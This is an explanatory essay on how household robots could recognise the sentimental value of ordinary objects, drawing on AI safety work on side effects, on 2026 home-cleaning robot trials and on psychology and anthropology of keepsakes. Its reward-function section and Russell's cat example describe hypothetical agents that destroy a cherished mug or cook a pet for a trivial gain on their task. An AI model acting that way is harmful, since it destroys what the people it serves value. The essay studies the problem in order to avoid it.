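# How household agents could recognise personal value that objects do not visibly show

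## Why would a household agent need to know what an object means to its owner?

A household agent is a robot or software system that acts on objects in a home for the people who live there. It might wash dishes, fold clothes, put toys away or throw out rubbish. Some objects need more care than others, most obviously because they are expensive or useful, but also because people value their history. A chair or a ticket stub may matter to one person because of where it came from or who once owned it, and that history often leaves no mark on the object. Recognising such value is a problem for robotics and for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people actually want. Much of the evidence comes from anthropology and consumer psychology, where researchers have long studied why people keep things.

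Suppose someone tells a household agent to clear a kitchen shelf that holds two mugs of the same make and colour, each with a chip in the rim. The owner bought one in a supermarket, and their late father drank from the other every day. The owner would hardly notice losing the supermarket mug but could not buy a replacement for their father's.

### What there is to know about the two mugs

An agent could try to establish what each mug is, who owns it, what it is useful for and what it means to somebody.

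An agent with a camera and ordinary image recognition can identify both objects as mugs. Ownership is harder to recognise from an image, but it doesn't distinguish the mugs, because both belong to the same person. An agent that knows the owner knows whose permission counts, but not how much that person would mind losing either mug. Someone else may mind more, such as a sister who also grieves for the father. Both mugs hold coffee and both have a chip that could cut a lip, so both are candidates for the bin if the agent judges by usefulness. They differ only in what they mean to the owner, and nothing on their surface shows it.

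Personal value is the worth an object has for a particular person beyond its price and usefulness. When that worth comes from a link to a person, event or time, it is called sentimental value. A memento is an object that someone keeps because it reminds them of a person, place or event. The father's mug is a memento with sentimental value. Personal value is the wider term, because someone may prize a pen that seems lucky without connecting it to any memory. Since personal value depends on the person, and the father's mug would mean nothing to a neighbour, no general catalogue of valuable objects could list it.

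### Rewards, features and side effects

In AI research an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers often write the goal down as a reward function, a formula that scores states of the world by how much a person wants them. The formula refers to features, which are properties of the world such as the number of broken vases. A toy reward function for the shelf could be

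R(s) = 5·C(s) − 3·B(s)

where s is a state of the kitchen, C(s) is 1 if the shelf is clear and 0 if it is not, and B(s) is the number of dishes the agent has smashed. The agent compares three plans: move both mugs to a cupboard, move the father's mug and bin the supermarket one, or bin both. Every plan clears the shelf and smashes nothing, so every plan scores 5. Now let the designer charge a tenth of a point for each minute of work, to discourage dawdling, and let finding cupboard space for a mug take a minute longer than dropping it in the bin. Leaving aside the time that all three plans share, the scores become 4.8, 4.9 and 5. The agent bins both mugs, for a gain of a tenth of a point.

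The designer could easily add a third term, −100·M(s), where M(s) is the number of mementos lost. Binning the father's mug would then be by far the worst thing the agent could do. But to work out M(s), the agent must know which mug the father drank from, and it can't tell that from a picture of two identical mugs without further information.

The loss of the father's mug would be a side effect, a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of how side effects arise, using the example of an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the agent will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but nobody can list everything in a real room that an agent could ruin. A reward function that covers only one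 aspect of the environment gives every other aspect a weight of zero, so even a very small gain on the task is enough to justify a large disruption elsewhere.

One remedy they discussed is to penalise change itself, for instance by measuring how far the room is from its starting state. An agent penalised this way would also resist changes that people make, so they suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Either version would make an agent more cautious, but wouldn't help it choose between the mugs, since removing one changes the kitchen as much as removing the other. They also proposed learning a penalty across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. That works for harms that nearly every household would recognise, but not for the loss of the father's mug, which matters in only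 one house.

### The candy wrapper, the phone and the cat

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) also describes a robot that finds stray objects while cleaning an office. It should throw out things that probably belong to nobody, such as a candy wrapper, and put aside things that might belong to somebody, such as a cellphone. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not very often. The paper treats this as a problem of "scalable oversight", its term for situations in which the right objective exists but is impractical to check every time.

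The wrapper and the phone raise a problem of ownership, which the agent can largely solve by identifying the kind of object. A rule that sorts objects by kind would do well in that office because phones nearly always belong to someone and wrappers rarely do. The rule would fail on the mugs, which are all of one kind, and on a wrapper that somebody had kept from a first date. The agent would still face the same choice between discarding an object, setting it aside and asking about it, and it could still ask only sparingly.

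Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in his June 2016 *Scientific American* essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A badly designed domestic robot cooks the cat for dinner because it has not registered that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell makes the partly commercial argument that one such incident would end the domestic robot industry, so manufacturers have strong reasons to get human values right. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* describes a talk in which he told the story more fully. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot's cameras pick up the family cat.

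The robot's reward function has a feature for nutrition and none for attachment. Russell proposed to fix this with three principles rather than by adding features one at a time. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices. He had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. For example, a robot can learn that someone values coffee by watching their morning routine. Russell granted that people differ from one another, and that they are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values.

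His second principle matters most for the mugs. An agent that is certain of a reward function with no term for mementos has no reason to hesitate before binning a mug, but one that assigns some probability to each mug being precious does. A mug kept by mistake takes up a little shelf space, while one binned by mistake may be gone for good.

The cat is an easy case, though. Almost every family with a cat would refuse to eat it, and there are reasons not to cook a pet that have nothing to do with sentiment, so a robot could learn the rule without having met this family. Russell expected machines to learn a great deal from the written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting. That record is full of cats and of dead parents' belongings, so an agent could learn from it that a plain mug is sometimes precious, but not which of these two mugs is.

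Today's robots draw on huge collections of images and text through vision-language models, which are AI models trained on those collections to take in both and answer in text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in early 2026 that several leading companies build their robot-control models on top of vision-language models. It also expected off-the-shelf models to do more of the reasoning in household tasks, including deciding where objects belong. Whether to put an object in the cupboard or the bin is one such decision, and researchers have begun to test how these models treat people's belongings.

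### Home robots in late 2026

Robots now clean some people's homes for money, mostly with human help. In July 2026, the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics announced a $30-an-hour pilot service for up to 1,000 households. The chores include vacuuming, cleaning kitchen counters and taking out the trash, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that by early December the company was also inviting selected households in Los Angeles, and that it usually sent two robots to each visit.

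A person at a central location operates each robot. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so the operator decides when to let the robot work alone and when to take over. How much of an hour's cleaning the robot does alone depends on the chore. Cornelia Weinzierl, Tau's cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copies the motions of a human pilot, which sensors transmit to it. These details come from Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of the magazine's test. The magazine's reporter had two visits. On one, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The other went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau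 had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. Paying customers now face the risk that the 2016 box-moving example illustrated with an imaginary vase.

Other companies are at a similar stage. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's home robot Neo did nothing autonomously in a newspaper's test, and that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would have to steer it through complicated chores. In China, the developer GigaAI has put a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots into household trials. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one of them serving bread and reheated chicken in a model apartment in under eight minutes.

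Experts disagree about how much of this amounts to useful work. Koch told a local television station that vacuuming goes well and that wiping a counter is feasible. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley with 40 years in the field, told the same station that it is too early. He said robots still have trouble picking objects up off the floor, and that sweeping, wiping counters and cleaning underneath things remain very difficult. Laundry is hard because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process from basket to ironing board. The best folding results come from narrower settings. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported on a purpose-built machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics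 that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Unlike the father's mug, those towels are interchangeable, and nobody in the building is attached to a particular one.

Epoch AI rated six household tasks by how well robots perform them without human control. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom were closest to real use, with most of the required skills working in controlled settings. Physical Intelligence's robots had tidied homes that were not in their training data, though they often failed at the first attempt. Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash and watering plants were further off, and cooking was furthest.

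In Epoch AI's tidying task, people may show or tell the robot where each category of item belongs, and a robot that sorts by category would put both mugs in the same place. In the trash task, the robot removes a bag that somebody has already filled. A robot could therefore pass both tasks without judging whether a particular object matters to anyone.

Remote operators only partly fill this gap. They know from a lifetime's experience that people keep their dead parents' things, but they are strangers to the household and see the shelf through the robot's cameras, where the two mugs still look identical. Customers may also hide evidence of what matters to them. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes how its reporter put away her mail and taped paper over photographs of herself before Tau's robots arrived, and kept the robots out of her bedroom and bathroom.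 These precautions were sensible, since the cameras stream to the company's headquarters, but they also hid some of the plainest signs of who lived there and what she cared about.

The way operators handle objects of uncertain value will probably still matter after they stop doing the work. Tau prices its cleanings low because it wants the data, and it keeps the unblurred footage indefinitely to train future models unless a customer asks for deletion. If operators clear away chipped mugs without asking, models trained on that footage may learn to do the same.

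## What makes an ordinary object personally valuable?

The two chipped mugs on the shelf are the same kind of object but different individuals. *Preschoolers' use of spatiotemporal history, appearance, and proper name* (2008), a psychology paper, describes people as seeing the world largely as individuals that are also members of kinds. An individual has visible features and a spatiotemporal history, the path it has taken through places and times. Either mug will do for someone who wants coffee, but the owner who misses their father wants the particular mug that was his. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have explained this preference in several ways, and a good way to compare their explanations is to ask what the father's mug has that a perfect copy would lack.

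### A link to a person or an event

A mug that belonged to someone's father can be personally valuable because of its link to him, but philosophers have had trouble fitting this into their theories of value. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, which is what it is like apart from its relations to anything else. Two mugs with the same intrinsic nature would then have the same intrinsic value, and the father's could be worth more only as a means to something else, such as pleasant memories. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that this view confuses two questions, whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from its relations. *Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2009) uses this distinction to argue that people value a sentimental object for its own sake because of its relations.

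Under Fletcher's definition, an object can have sentimental value if a person or an animal owned, used, gave or received it within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or if somebody used or acquired it during a significant experience. The mug the father used for his daily coffee qualifies. An employer's mug would not if the relationship was purely commercial, because Fletcher thought that sentimental value requires some warm feeling to have existed. He admitted that the definition doesn't explain why such relations only sometimes produce sentimental value. This is a large gap, since the father also used a washing-up brush, which his child may have thrown out without hesitation.

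People may also become attached to something only after the part of their lives it belongs to has ended. *On Sentimental Value* (2025), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), gives the example of former houses, neighbourhoods and daily routines, which can become deeply sentimental when people look back on them, even if they were emotionally neutral at the time. If asked about the mug while the father was alive, its owner might truthfully have said that it wasn't special.

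Anthony Hatzimoysis, who wrote about sentimental value a few years before Fletcher, chose broken ivory combs and sea pebbles as examples because they have no use or have lost the one they had. He agreed that people value such things for their own sake, but he disliked the usual term for this, "final value", since a keepsake is hardly the ultimate aim of anything people do. He proposed "complete value" instead. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replied that "final" here means only the opposite of "as a means", so their disagreement on this point seems to be about terminology.

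Fletcher also responded to the objection that the owner values the mug only as a means to the pleasure of remembering the father. If that were so, the owner should be willing to exchange it for an album of home videos that brings back happy memories more reliably, but Fletcher thought people would refuse. A big enough benefit might persuade them, but they could still reasonably regret losing the mug, whereas someone who trades a smaller amount of a good for a larger amount of the same good has nothing to regret. Fletcher also pointed out that people cherish some mementos of the dead that make them unhappier overall, often knowing that they have this effect. He doubted that any argument here could be conclusive, and his own rests on judgements about what people would do, not on experiments. Still, the painful mementos are hard to reconcile with the idea that people value keepsakes only for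 the pleasure they bring.

Yang (2015), in *Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation*, tested whether sentimental value slows hedonic adaptation, the way enjoyment of a possession wears off. People's enjoyment of Christmas gifts faded more slowly than their enjoyment of Christmas purchases. Gifts and purchases may be different sorts of things, so another study held the items constant. A further study created sentimental value in the laboratory and tracked its effect for up to nine months. Both gave the same result. The benefits people got from an object's features declined for every item, but sentimental value usually did not. Objects with more associations had more sentimental value, and enjoyment of them faded more slowly.

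Yang later published this research with Jeff Galak of Carnegie Mellon University, in a paper of seven studies. Martinovich (2016), in *Sentimental Value*, quotes her advice to invest in experiences that give objects sentimental value. This advice is compatible with Fletcher's view that nobody could create sentimental value by aiming at it, because he allowed that people can aim at the relationship or experience it grows from. A bigger limitation is that nine months is short compared with the decades for which people keep a parent's things. Enjoying an object is also not quite the same as being unwilling to part with it.

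### Something that touch leaves behind

A photograph also links the owner to the father, as does his name on an old envelope. Some psychologists think that people treat a treasured object as more than a reminder, as if something of the person were still in it.

Bruce Hood of the University of Bristol and Paul Bloom of Yale showed children aged three to six a conjurer's cabinet, presented as a machine that could copy any object. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Liking an object was not enough to produce this reaction. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) reports that children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for these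 attachment objects than for a favourite toy.

The machine also "copied" a metal goblet. Six-year-olds who heard that the goblet was special because of its precious metal thought the copy was worth as much as the original, but those who heard that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II often valued the original more.

Hood and Bloom likened this to the adult idea of essences, invisible properties that people treat as physically real and that make an object unique. Their results fit that idea but don't require it, since a child who connects the goblet with the Queen also has a reason to prefer the original. The results more firmly show that from an early age people can care about an individual object for reasons that don't depend on anything they can see. The university also describes a Bristol girl called Laurel who lost a knitted toy named Mouse. Someone knitted her a copy from a photograph,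 and she was delighted with it but never grew as attached to it. She had spotted the difference, so her case, unlike the experiment with the fake machine, can't separate the effect of looks from that of history.

*Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) tries to separate three reasons why people might buy things that celebrities once owned. Buyers might like the association, expect to resell at a profit, or believe that some essence of the owner passed into the object by touch, which psychologists call contagion. In one experiment, participants said how willing they would be to buy a famous person's sweater if it had been sterilised, or if they could never resell it. ScienceBlog's *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein* summarises the results. When people liked the celebrity, sterilising the sweater made them less willing to buy it, and a ban on resale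 had comparatively little effect. When they despised the celebrity, sterilising made them more willing to buy it and the ban made them less willing.

Newman and Bloom's later paper, *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (2014), reports that at real auctions, more physical contact between an object and its owner went with higher final bids if the owner was well liked, as John F. Kennedy was, and lower bids if the owner was disliked, like the fraudster Bernard Madoff. If families feel the same way, the father's mug is precious partly because he held it and drank from it every morning, and a mug he had only bought and wrapped would mean less.

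The 2011 experiments should be interpreted with caution. In July 2024, Chan, Jin and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects* that they knew of no published direct replication. They planned one with at least 1,200 participants, and PCI Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before data collection, has approved the plan. They also noted an argument that association and contagion are not independent, because picturing a person in contact with an object helps to build the association between the two. A review, *Catching up with magical contagion*, concluded that an essence can seem to pass into an object without physical contact. This lets the theory cover more cases but makes contagion harder to distinguish from association. The participants were also judging strangers' clothes, so the experiments can't show how much association and contagion would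 each contribute within a family, where an object like the father's mug has no resale value.

### Evidence that something happened

Another explanation doesn't depend on people believing in essences. Grayson and Shulman (2000), in *Indexicality and the verification function of irreplaceable possessions*, borrowed the idea of an index from semiotics, the study of signs. An index is a sign with a real connection to the thing it stands for, as a footprint has to a foot. A drawing of a footprint may look just like one, but it doesn't show that anybody walked there. Grayson and Shulman argued that irreplaceable possessions have this kind of connection to their owners' lives and so let people verify moments from their own past. Two empirical studies supported this argument. A perfect copy of the father's mug would look right but, like the drawing, wouldn't be evidence of the past, because he never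 held it.

Some objects can verify the past only to people who already know their history. A dated ticket stub might convince a stranger that its owner went to the concert, but the father's mug is evidence only to people who remember him drinking from it or have heard about it from someone who does.

Grayson and Shulman also wrote that people choose which moments they want to verify, which may fill part of the gap in Fletcher's definition. The washing-up brush is as closely connected to the father as the mug is, but his child may not want to remember the washing-up.

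A story can make an object more valuable even if it is invented. *Curious afterlives*, a paper on the appeal of criminals' corpses, describes an experiment in which Glenn and Walker bought ornaments, ashtrays and toys from thrift stores for no more than a couple of dollars each. They asked writers to make up a story about each object, then auctioned the objects with their stories. The objects' value rose by an average of 2,700%. Since the stories were fictional and free to read, buyers were apparently paying to own the object a story was about, although some may simply have been generous because the proceeds went to charity. *Curious afterlives* adds that a story about one ashtray would not have made a similar ashtray more valuable. This is plausible, but it is an assumption rather than a result of the experiment.

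### Part of a person, part of a family

People also treasure things that connect them to nobody else, such as the lucky pen. Belk (1988), in *Possessions and the Extended Self*, argued that possessions contribute greatly to people's identities and reflect them. The underlying idea, that the self includes the things people regard as their own, goes back at least to the psychologist William James in 1890. A pianist's piano can matter because of who the pianist is or hopes to be, even if nobody famous or beloved ever touched it.

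Belk's paper was very influential but drew criticism. The marketing scholar Joel Cohen replied in 1989 with "An Over-Extended Self?", and the controversy turned into a dispute about how marketing researchers should work. The theory is also too broad to distinguish the two mugs by itself. Both belong to the owner, so both are in some sense part of the extended self, and we need one of the other theories to explain why losing the supermarket mug would hardly matter.

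It may also describe some cultures better than others. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact duplicates, and to value an original and its copy. On a scale up to 100, Americans gave an average of 78.5 to a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy and 28.6 to its duplicate. Indian respondents gave 59.9 and 49.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet both groups valued an original moon rock or dinosaur bone well above a copy. Kennedy may have meant less to people in India, so a follow-up with 609 adults used a sweater belonging to each respondent's favourite living celebrity. Indian respondents valued this original more than the copy, but by a smaller margin than Americans did.

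Gjersoe and colleagues concluded that Americans value unique individuals, and therefore those individuals' belongings, more than Indians do. They did not think weaker beliefs about contagion could explain the gap, because earlier studies had found such beliefs to be, if anything, stronger in India. If they are right, believing that something of a person rubs off on a sweater does not make the sweater valuable to someone unless they also prize having that trace. However, a celebrity's sweater is a poor proxy for a parent's mug, and these results don't show that Indian families care less about a dead father's things.

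An object sometimes matters most to someone other than the person who keeps it. The anthropologist Annette Weiner wrote about inalienable possessions, which a group must not sell or give away because they make its ancestors and history tangible. Anthropologists had studied these mainly among indigenous peoples, but Curasi, Price and Arnould (2004), in *How Individuals' Cherished Possessions Become Families' Inalienable Wealth*, looked for them in middle-class American families. They interviewed 38 people from 15 families in depth, some more than once, and added 70 shorter interviews.

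Many of these people saw themselves more as guardians of their heirlooms than as owners. Maria kept a brooch from her aunt in a safety deposit box. It was not to her taste and she had never really worn it, but she would never give it away because it was part of the family's history. Josie, aged 83, looked after a sword that her grandfather was said to have carried in the American Civil War. She had inherited it as a toddler and had no memories of him with it, so its value to her can't come from personal memory.

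One person's keepsake becomes a family heirloom in large part through the stories told about it. Mrs Thompson, aged 72, had a ring from her late husband and wanted it to stay in the family. She had repeatedly told her daughter how the couple's love survived the war, and her granddaughter already planned to pass on both the ring and the story.

Matilda, aged 76, cherished a seascape that she and her husband had bought on impulse with the money they had saved for a new dryer. It reminded her of a freer time. She had told her children about other treasured objects many times but never about this one, and although they had grown up with the painting, they were surprised to learn that she cherished it. Curasi and colleagues suggest that the purchase did not fit the careful, conservative family that Matilda wanted her children to remember.

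The interviews began with inherited objects and did not include families who had become worse off over the past generation, so the study can't show how common heirlooms are. One father and son insisted that they would sell any object for the right price.

### How meaning builds up, fades and comes off

Both mugs began as goods on a shop shelf. The anthropologist Igor Kopytoff proposed in 1986 that things have biographies, as people do. A commodity is interchangeable with anything else of the same price. It becomes singular when somebody takes it out of exchange and treats it as one of a kind. Curasi and colleagues note in their summary of his argument that objects can move in either direction. People may sell a thing, then give it as a gift, later keep it as something that must not leave the family, and eventually put it back on the market, and its material need not change at any point.

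Whether an object becomes more or less meaningful over time seems to depend on why its owner values it. In *Trajectories across the lifespan of possession-self relationships*, Karanika and Hogg (2012) asked 30 Greek women to tell the stories of their lives and of the possessions that mattered to them. Things that represented ties to loved ones tended to become more important over the years, and the women did not want to replace them even with exact replicas. Things that had made them feel distinctive or independent tended to become less important, and the women got rid of them willingly and often bought replacements. Possessions they linked with recreation or security stayed equally important.

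One of the women, Mina, had borrowed some classical furniture from her mother-in-law. She preferred modern furniture, bought some, and planned to return the borrowed pieces. Then her mother-in-law died, and Mina kept them and came to love them. Neither the furniture nor, by her own account, her taste had changed. Anyone relying on what Mina wanted before the death would have been wrong about what she wanted afterwards.

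These women were recalling the past and were recruited partly through one another, so the three patterns are suggestive at best. They fit reasonably well with Yang's experiments, in which sentimental value usually persisted over months. The interviews suggest that it can also rise over years. Sentimental value can outlast the feelings that created it. Fletcher's example is former lovers who have become indifferent or even hostile to each other, while objects from their time together keep their sentimental value.

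People can remember that an object mattered after forgetting why. In Forster's *Howards End* (1910), the Schlegel siblings own a marble-topped chiffonier that their mother had prized, though they can no longer remember the reason. The next generation may not even know that it was prized. Curasi and colleagues found that when families did not tell an object's story, younger relatives either knew nothing of the object or had no feeling for it.

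People also deliberately remove personal meaning from objects, through practices the anthropologist Grant McCracken called divestment rituals. New owners clean and redecorate a house partly to remove its associations with the family who lived there before, and people who are about to give something away may first remove their own associations from it. Wiping a phone before selling it protects the seller's privacy, but it can also feel like a divestment ritual. The sterilised sweater is a rough laboratory version of the same practice, except that a stranger does the cleaning.

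### What the two mugs do and do not have in common

Most of these explanations can be true of the father's mug at once, but they differ on what is lost when something happens to it. If somebody scrubs away a tea stain that the father left, and the mug matters only through its association with him, little is lost, because it is still the mug he used. But if the owner feels that something of him remains in it, the scrubbing may have removed exactly what they wanted to keep, and the cleaner has done harm without discarding anything. If the owner dies and nobody else knows the story, the mug's past is unchanged, but it can no longer serve anyone as proof of those mornings and cannot become an heirloom.

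On nearly every account, a perfect copy of something that belonged to a person's father lacks the original's personal value. He never owned or touched the copy, it is not evidence of anything he did, and no family has handed it down. The exception is the extended-self account, which also covers things that people are happy to replace. A woman who values her laptop because it makes her feel independent will probably accept another of the same model. The kind of object is a fair guide to that sort of personal value, whereas sentimental value depends on the particular object.

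Suppose a visitor washes both mugs and swaps their places without the owner noticing. For the next year, the owner drinks from the supermarket mug and thinks of their father. The comfort is real, but a psychologist who measured it would find it attached to the wrong mug. By Fletcher's definition, the sentimental value has stayed with the mug the father used. The owner would very likely agree on learning of the swap, and would want the right mug back. Their feelings depended on a false belief about the mug's past, and they could be mistaken in this way only because they cared about that past.

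An object's appearance can still be evidence of its past. A stain or a name on the base might identify the mug as the father's, and a laboratory might find traces of him on the rim. But these traces do not make the mug valuable, since it would be the same mug without them. He also drank from plenty of other cups, so proof that he drank from this one would not show whether his child wanted to keep it.

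## How often is personal value invisible?

The father's mug could be a rare case. If nearly everything people treasured were a photograph or a wedding ring, an agent could protect those and clear away the rest with little risk. Researchers have asked several hundred people to point out the things in their homes that matter to them, and the answers give some idea of how many of those things a stranger would overlook.

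A stranger can miss an object's value because the object is in a drawer, or because it is on a shelf and nothing sets it apart. An agent can find the first object by opening the drawer, but looking more closely at the second may not reveal its value. *Too Much 'Stuff' and the Wrong Space* (Marco, Williams and Oliveira, 2020) treats value and visibility as separate characteristics of possessions.

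### What people name when somebody asks

The largest study is *The Meaning of Things* (Csikszentmihalyi and Halton, 1981). In 1977 their team interviewed three generations of each of 82 families in Chicago and the adjacent suburb of Evanston, a total of 79 children, 150 parents and 86 grandparents. Half the families were upper-middle class and half lower-middle class. The interviewers visited people at home and asked which things there were special to them, why each one was special, where it was kept, how they had got it and what it would mean to be without it. They chose the vague word "special" so that people could decide for themselves what made an object matter.

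People named 1,694 things, slightly more than five each. The true number is a little higher, because the researchers counted a collective answer such as "my plants" as one object (Csikszentmihalyi and Halton, *Coding categories and definitions*, 1981, an appendix to the book). They sorted the objects into 41 categories. Furniture was the most common, named by 36% of people, followed by visual art (26%) and photographs (23%). Books, stereos, musical instruments and televisions were each named by 21% or 22%, and plates, a category that included cups and mugs, by 15%.

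The ten most popular categories covered only about half of the objects. The other half fell into 31 categories, each mentioned by fewer than one person in ten. An agent that protected only the popular categories would leave about half of these special objects unprotected, and it would also protect many objects, such as chairs, that nobody cared about.

Age made a large difference. Among the children, 46% named a stereo and 10% a photograph, compared with 6% and 37% of the grandparents. Children mostly chose things they could do something with. One boy liked silverware because its jagged edges made patterns in his food, whereas older people usually valued it for the relatives and occasions it recalled. About 48% of children gave a memory as a reason for at least one object, compared with 84% of grandparents. It is therefore hard to tell what an object means from its type alone, without knowing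 whose it is.

The researchers also classified the 7,875 reasons people gave. They published a full breakdown for nine of the ten most popular categories, covering 2,930 reasons. Adding up their counts shows that 35% of these reasons concerned memories or other people, and 32% concerned the owner's self or experiences, such as the enjoyment of playing records. Only 21% concerned the object's physical qualities, workmanship, style or usefulness. The rest were mostly personal values and associations, such as religion or having received the object as a gift.

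Aesthetic qualities made up only 16% of the reasons people gave for cherishing paintings and prints, about the same as memories, even though people presumably hang them to look at them. The same was true of sculpture. One woman's special objects included a clumsy epoxy copy of the Venus de Milo that she had won at a sales demonstration. She would have felt bad without it because she had worked hard to get it. A visitor judging it by its looks probably would not have guessed that she valued it.

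These percentages don't measure how often personal value is invisible. A photograph of a dead brother matters because of a memory, but anyone can see that it is a picture of somebody. Many of the reasons about enjoyment were for televisions and stereos, and an agent needs no special insight to leave a working television alone. The percentages do show that only a minority of the reasons people gave were about the object's own qualities. Csikszentmihalyi and Halton also found that almost any kind of object could carry almost any kind of meaning, and one person cherished a television for its memories.

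### Valued things in plain sight

Two of the grandmothers in the Chicago study lived on different floors of the same high-rise. Both were widows over eighty, and they had identical flats and much the same furniture and other belongings. One woman could think of no special objects at first, but eventually remembered a shower attachment from her daughter, which she liked because the spray massaged her. The other had dozens of special objects and hardly knew where to begin. Three were in her bathroom, including her husband's shaving kit, which she had attended to every day in the 25 years since his death.

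An agent that judged these flats by their contents would treat them alike, so it would either pester the first woman about things she didn't care about or throw out something precious to the second. An old razor in a bathroom cabinet is the sort of thing a helper would remove when tidying.

In *AutoTopography*, Petrelli, Whittaker and Brockmeier (2008) looked specifically at mementos. Sixteen parents of young children, from 12 families, showed the researchers around the public rooms of their homes (such as a lounge), family rooms (such as a kitchen) and personal rooms (such as a study). In each kind of room, each parent chose three objects related to their own life and explained them. Some chose more, for a total of 159 objects.

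| Kind of memento | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday things | 28% | a mug, a teapot, a stepladder |
| Memorabilia, which have a function but are not in regular use | 20% | a rocking horse, a stereoscope |
| Professional art | 17% | paintings, prints |
| Photographs | 16% | a rare picture of a father who died young |
| Art by family or friends | 11% | mostly young children's work |
| Idiosyncratic things | 8% | a café receipt, a jar of a father's ashes |

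The researchers had not expected so many everyday things or so few photographs. Six of the sixteen people chose no photographs, though they had some on display.

One participant's first choice was a broken mug. They would never use it again but said they "can't quite bear to throw it away". They had bought it nearly twenty years earlier, while working in publishing in London during a fulfilling stretch of their career, and it had later stood in the kitchen of their first house. It had no connection to a death or to anyone famous.

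Another participant still used their father's stepladder and let the children, who had never known their grandfather, play with his car keys. The children left the keys on the lawn, and the participant ran over the keys with the mower. The participant preferred this to having kept the keys safe in a cupboard, because the children had enjoyed them for years. An agent that correctly recognised the keys as a memento would still have responded wrongly by locking them away.

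Petrelli and colleagues pointed out that people can tell by looking at a wedding photograph why it matters to its owner, but not with a café bill or a teapot. Even someone who lives with the owner may not understand. One woman kept a perpetual calendar that she had played with as a child at her grandmother's. She said that such things are sometimes impossible to communicate, and that her husband would ask why she kept it.

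What people do to an object can make its value easier to see. The café receipt was for two hot chocolates in Buenos Aires on Christmas Day 1997, during a trip a couple had won in a newspaper competition. They later learned that the woman had been pregnant at the time. In the guidebook where they had left it, the receipt looked like any other fading receipt. When they came across it again, they framed it, and now any visitor can tell that it means something to somebody.

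Outsiders may understand what a kind of object usually means without recognising what a particular one means to its owner. In *Valuing Things*, Richins (1994) distinguished the public meanings of possessions from their private meanings, and described three studies that assessed both for the possessions people value most. The two kinds of meaning were similar in some ways and different in others. But even a stranger who agreed with the owner about what wedding rings mean couldn't tell which of two plain rings in a dish had belonged to the owner's grandmother.

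### Valued things in cupboards and lofts

About a quarter of the mementos on the home tours were in cupboards and drawers. Sometimes the owners were protecting china or glass, but nearly half of the hidden objects related to the distant past. Thirteen people showed or mentioned a box, drawer or chest of keepsakes, often in an attic or deep in a wardrobe. They seldom opened these collections, and Petrelli and colleagues thought this was part of the collections' power, since people stop noticing what they see every day.

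Most of the participants chose at least one object connected with a sad event such as a death or a divorce. They kept two-thirds of these objects in personal rooms, the rest in family rooms and none in public rooms, so a robot that cleaned only the lounge would not come across any of them.

The true share of mementos in storage may well be higher than a quarter. The researchers asked for three objects from each kind of room, and it is easier to point to something on a shelf than to remember what is in the loft. People may also hold back what is most private. In Chicago, a successful lawyer described most of his possessions with detachment until the interviewer asked, near the end, about his most private object. He then took the interviewer to the basement and carefully unpacked a trombone from an old chest. He had played it in college and still played it there when his responsibilities became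 too much. Without that question, he might never have mentioned it.

But many stored things are not precious. In *What is in your drawers*, Woodward (2026) studied what she calls "dormant things", objects that people in Britain keep in drawers and attics although they are neither special nor in use. People keep some of these for practical reasons. For example, they probably keep old glasses because an optician can put new lenses into frames that already fit, as Woodward suggested in the *Dormant Things Blog* (2015).

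Other stored things matter to somebody who lives elsewhere. Owen and Boyer, in *Holding on to childhood things*, describe young British renters who lack space and rely on their parents to store their childhood belongings. These things fill lofts and cupboards because they have no place in everyday life but "cannot be thrown away". An agent in the parents' house might find a box that nobody there has touched for ten years, and nobody there may know what is in it.

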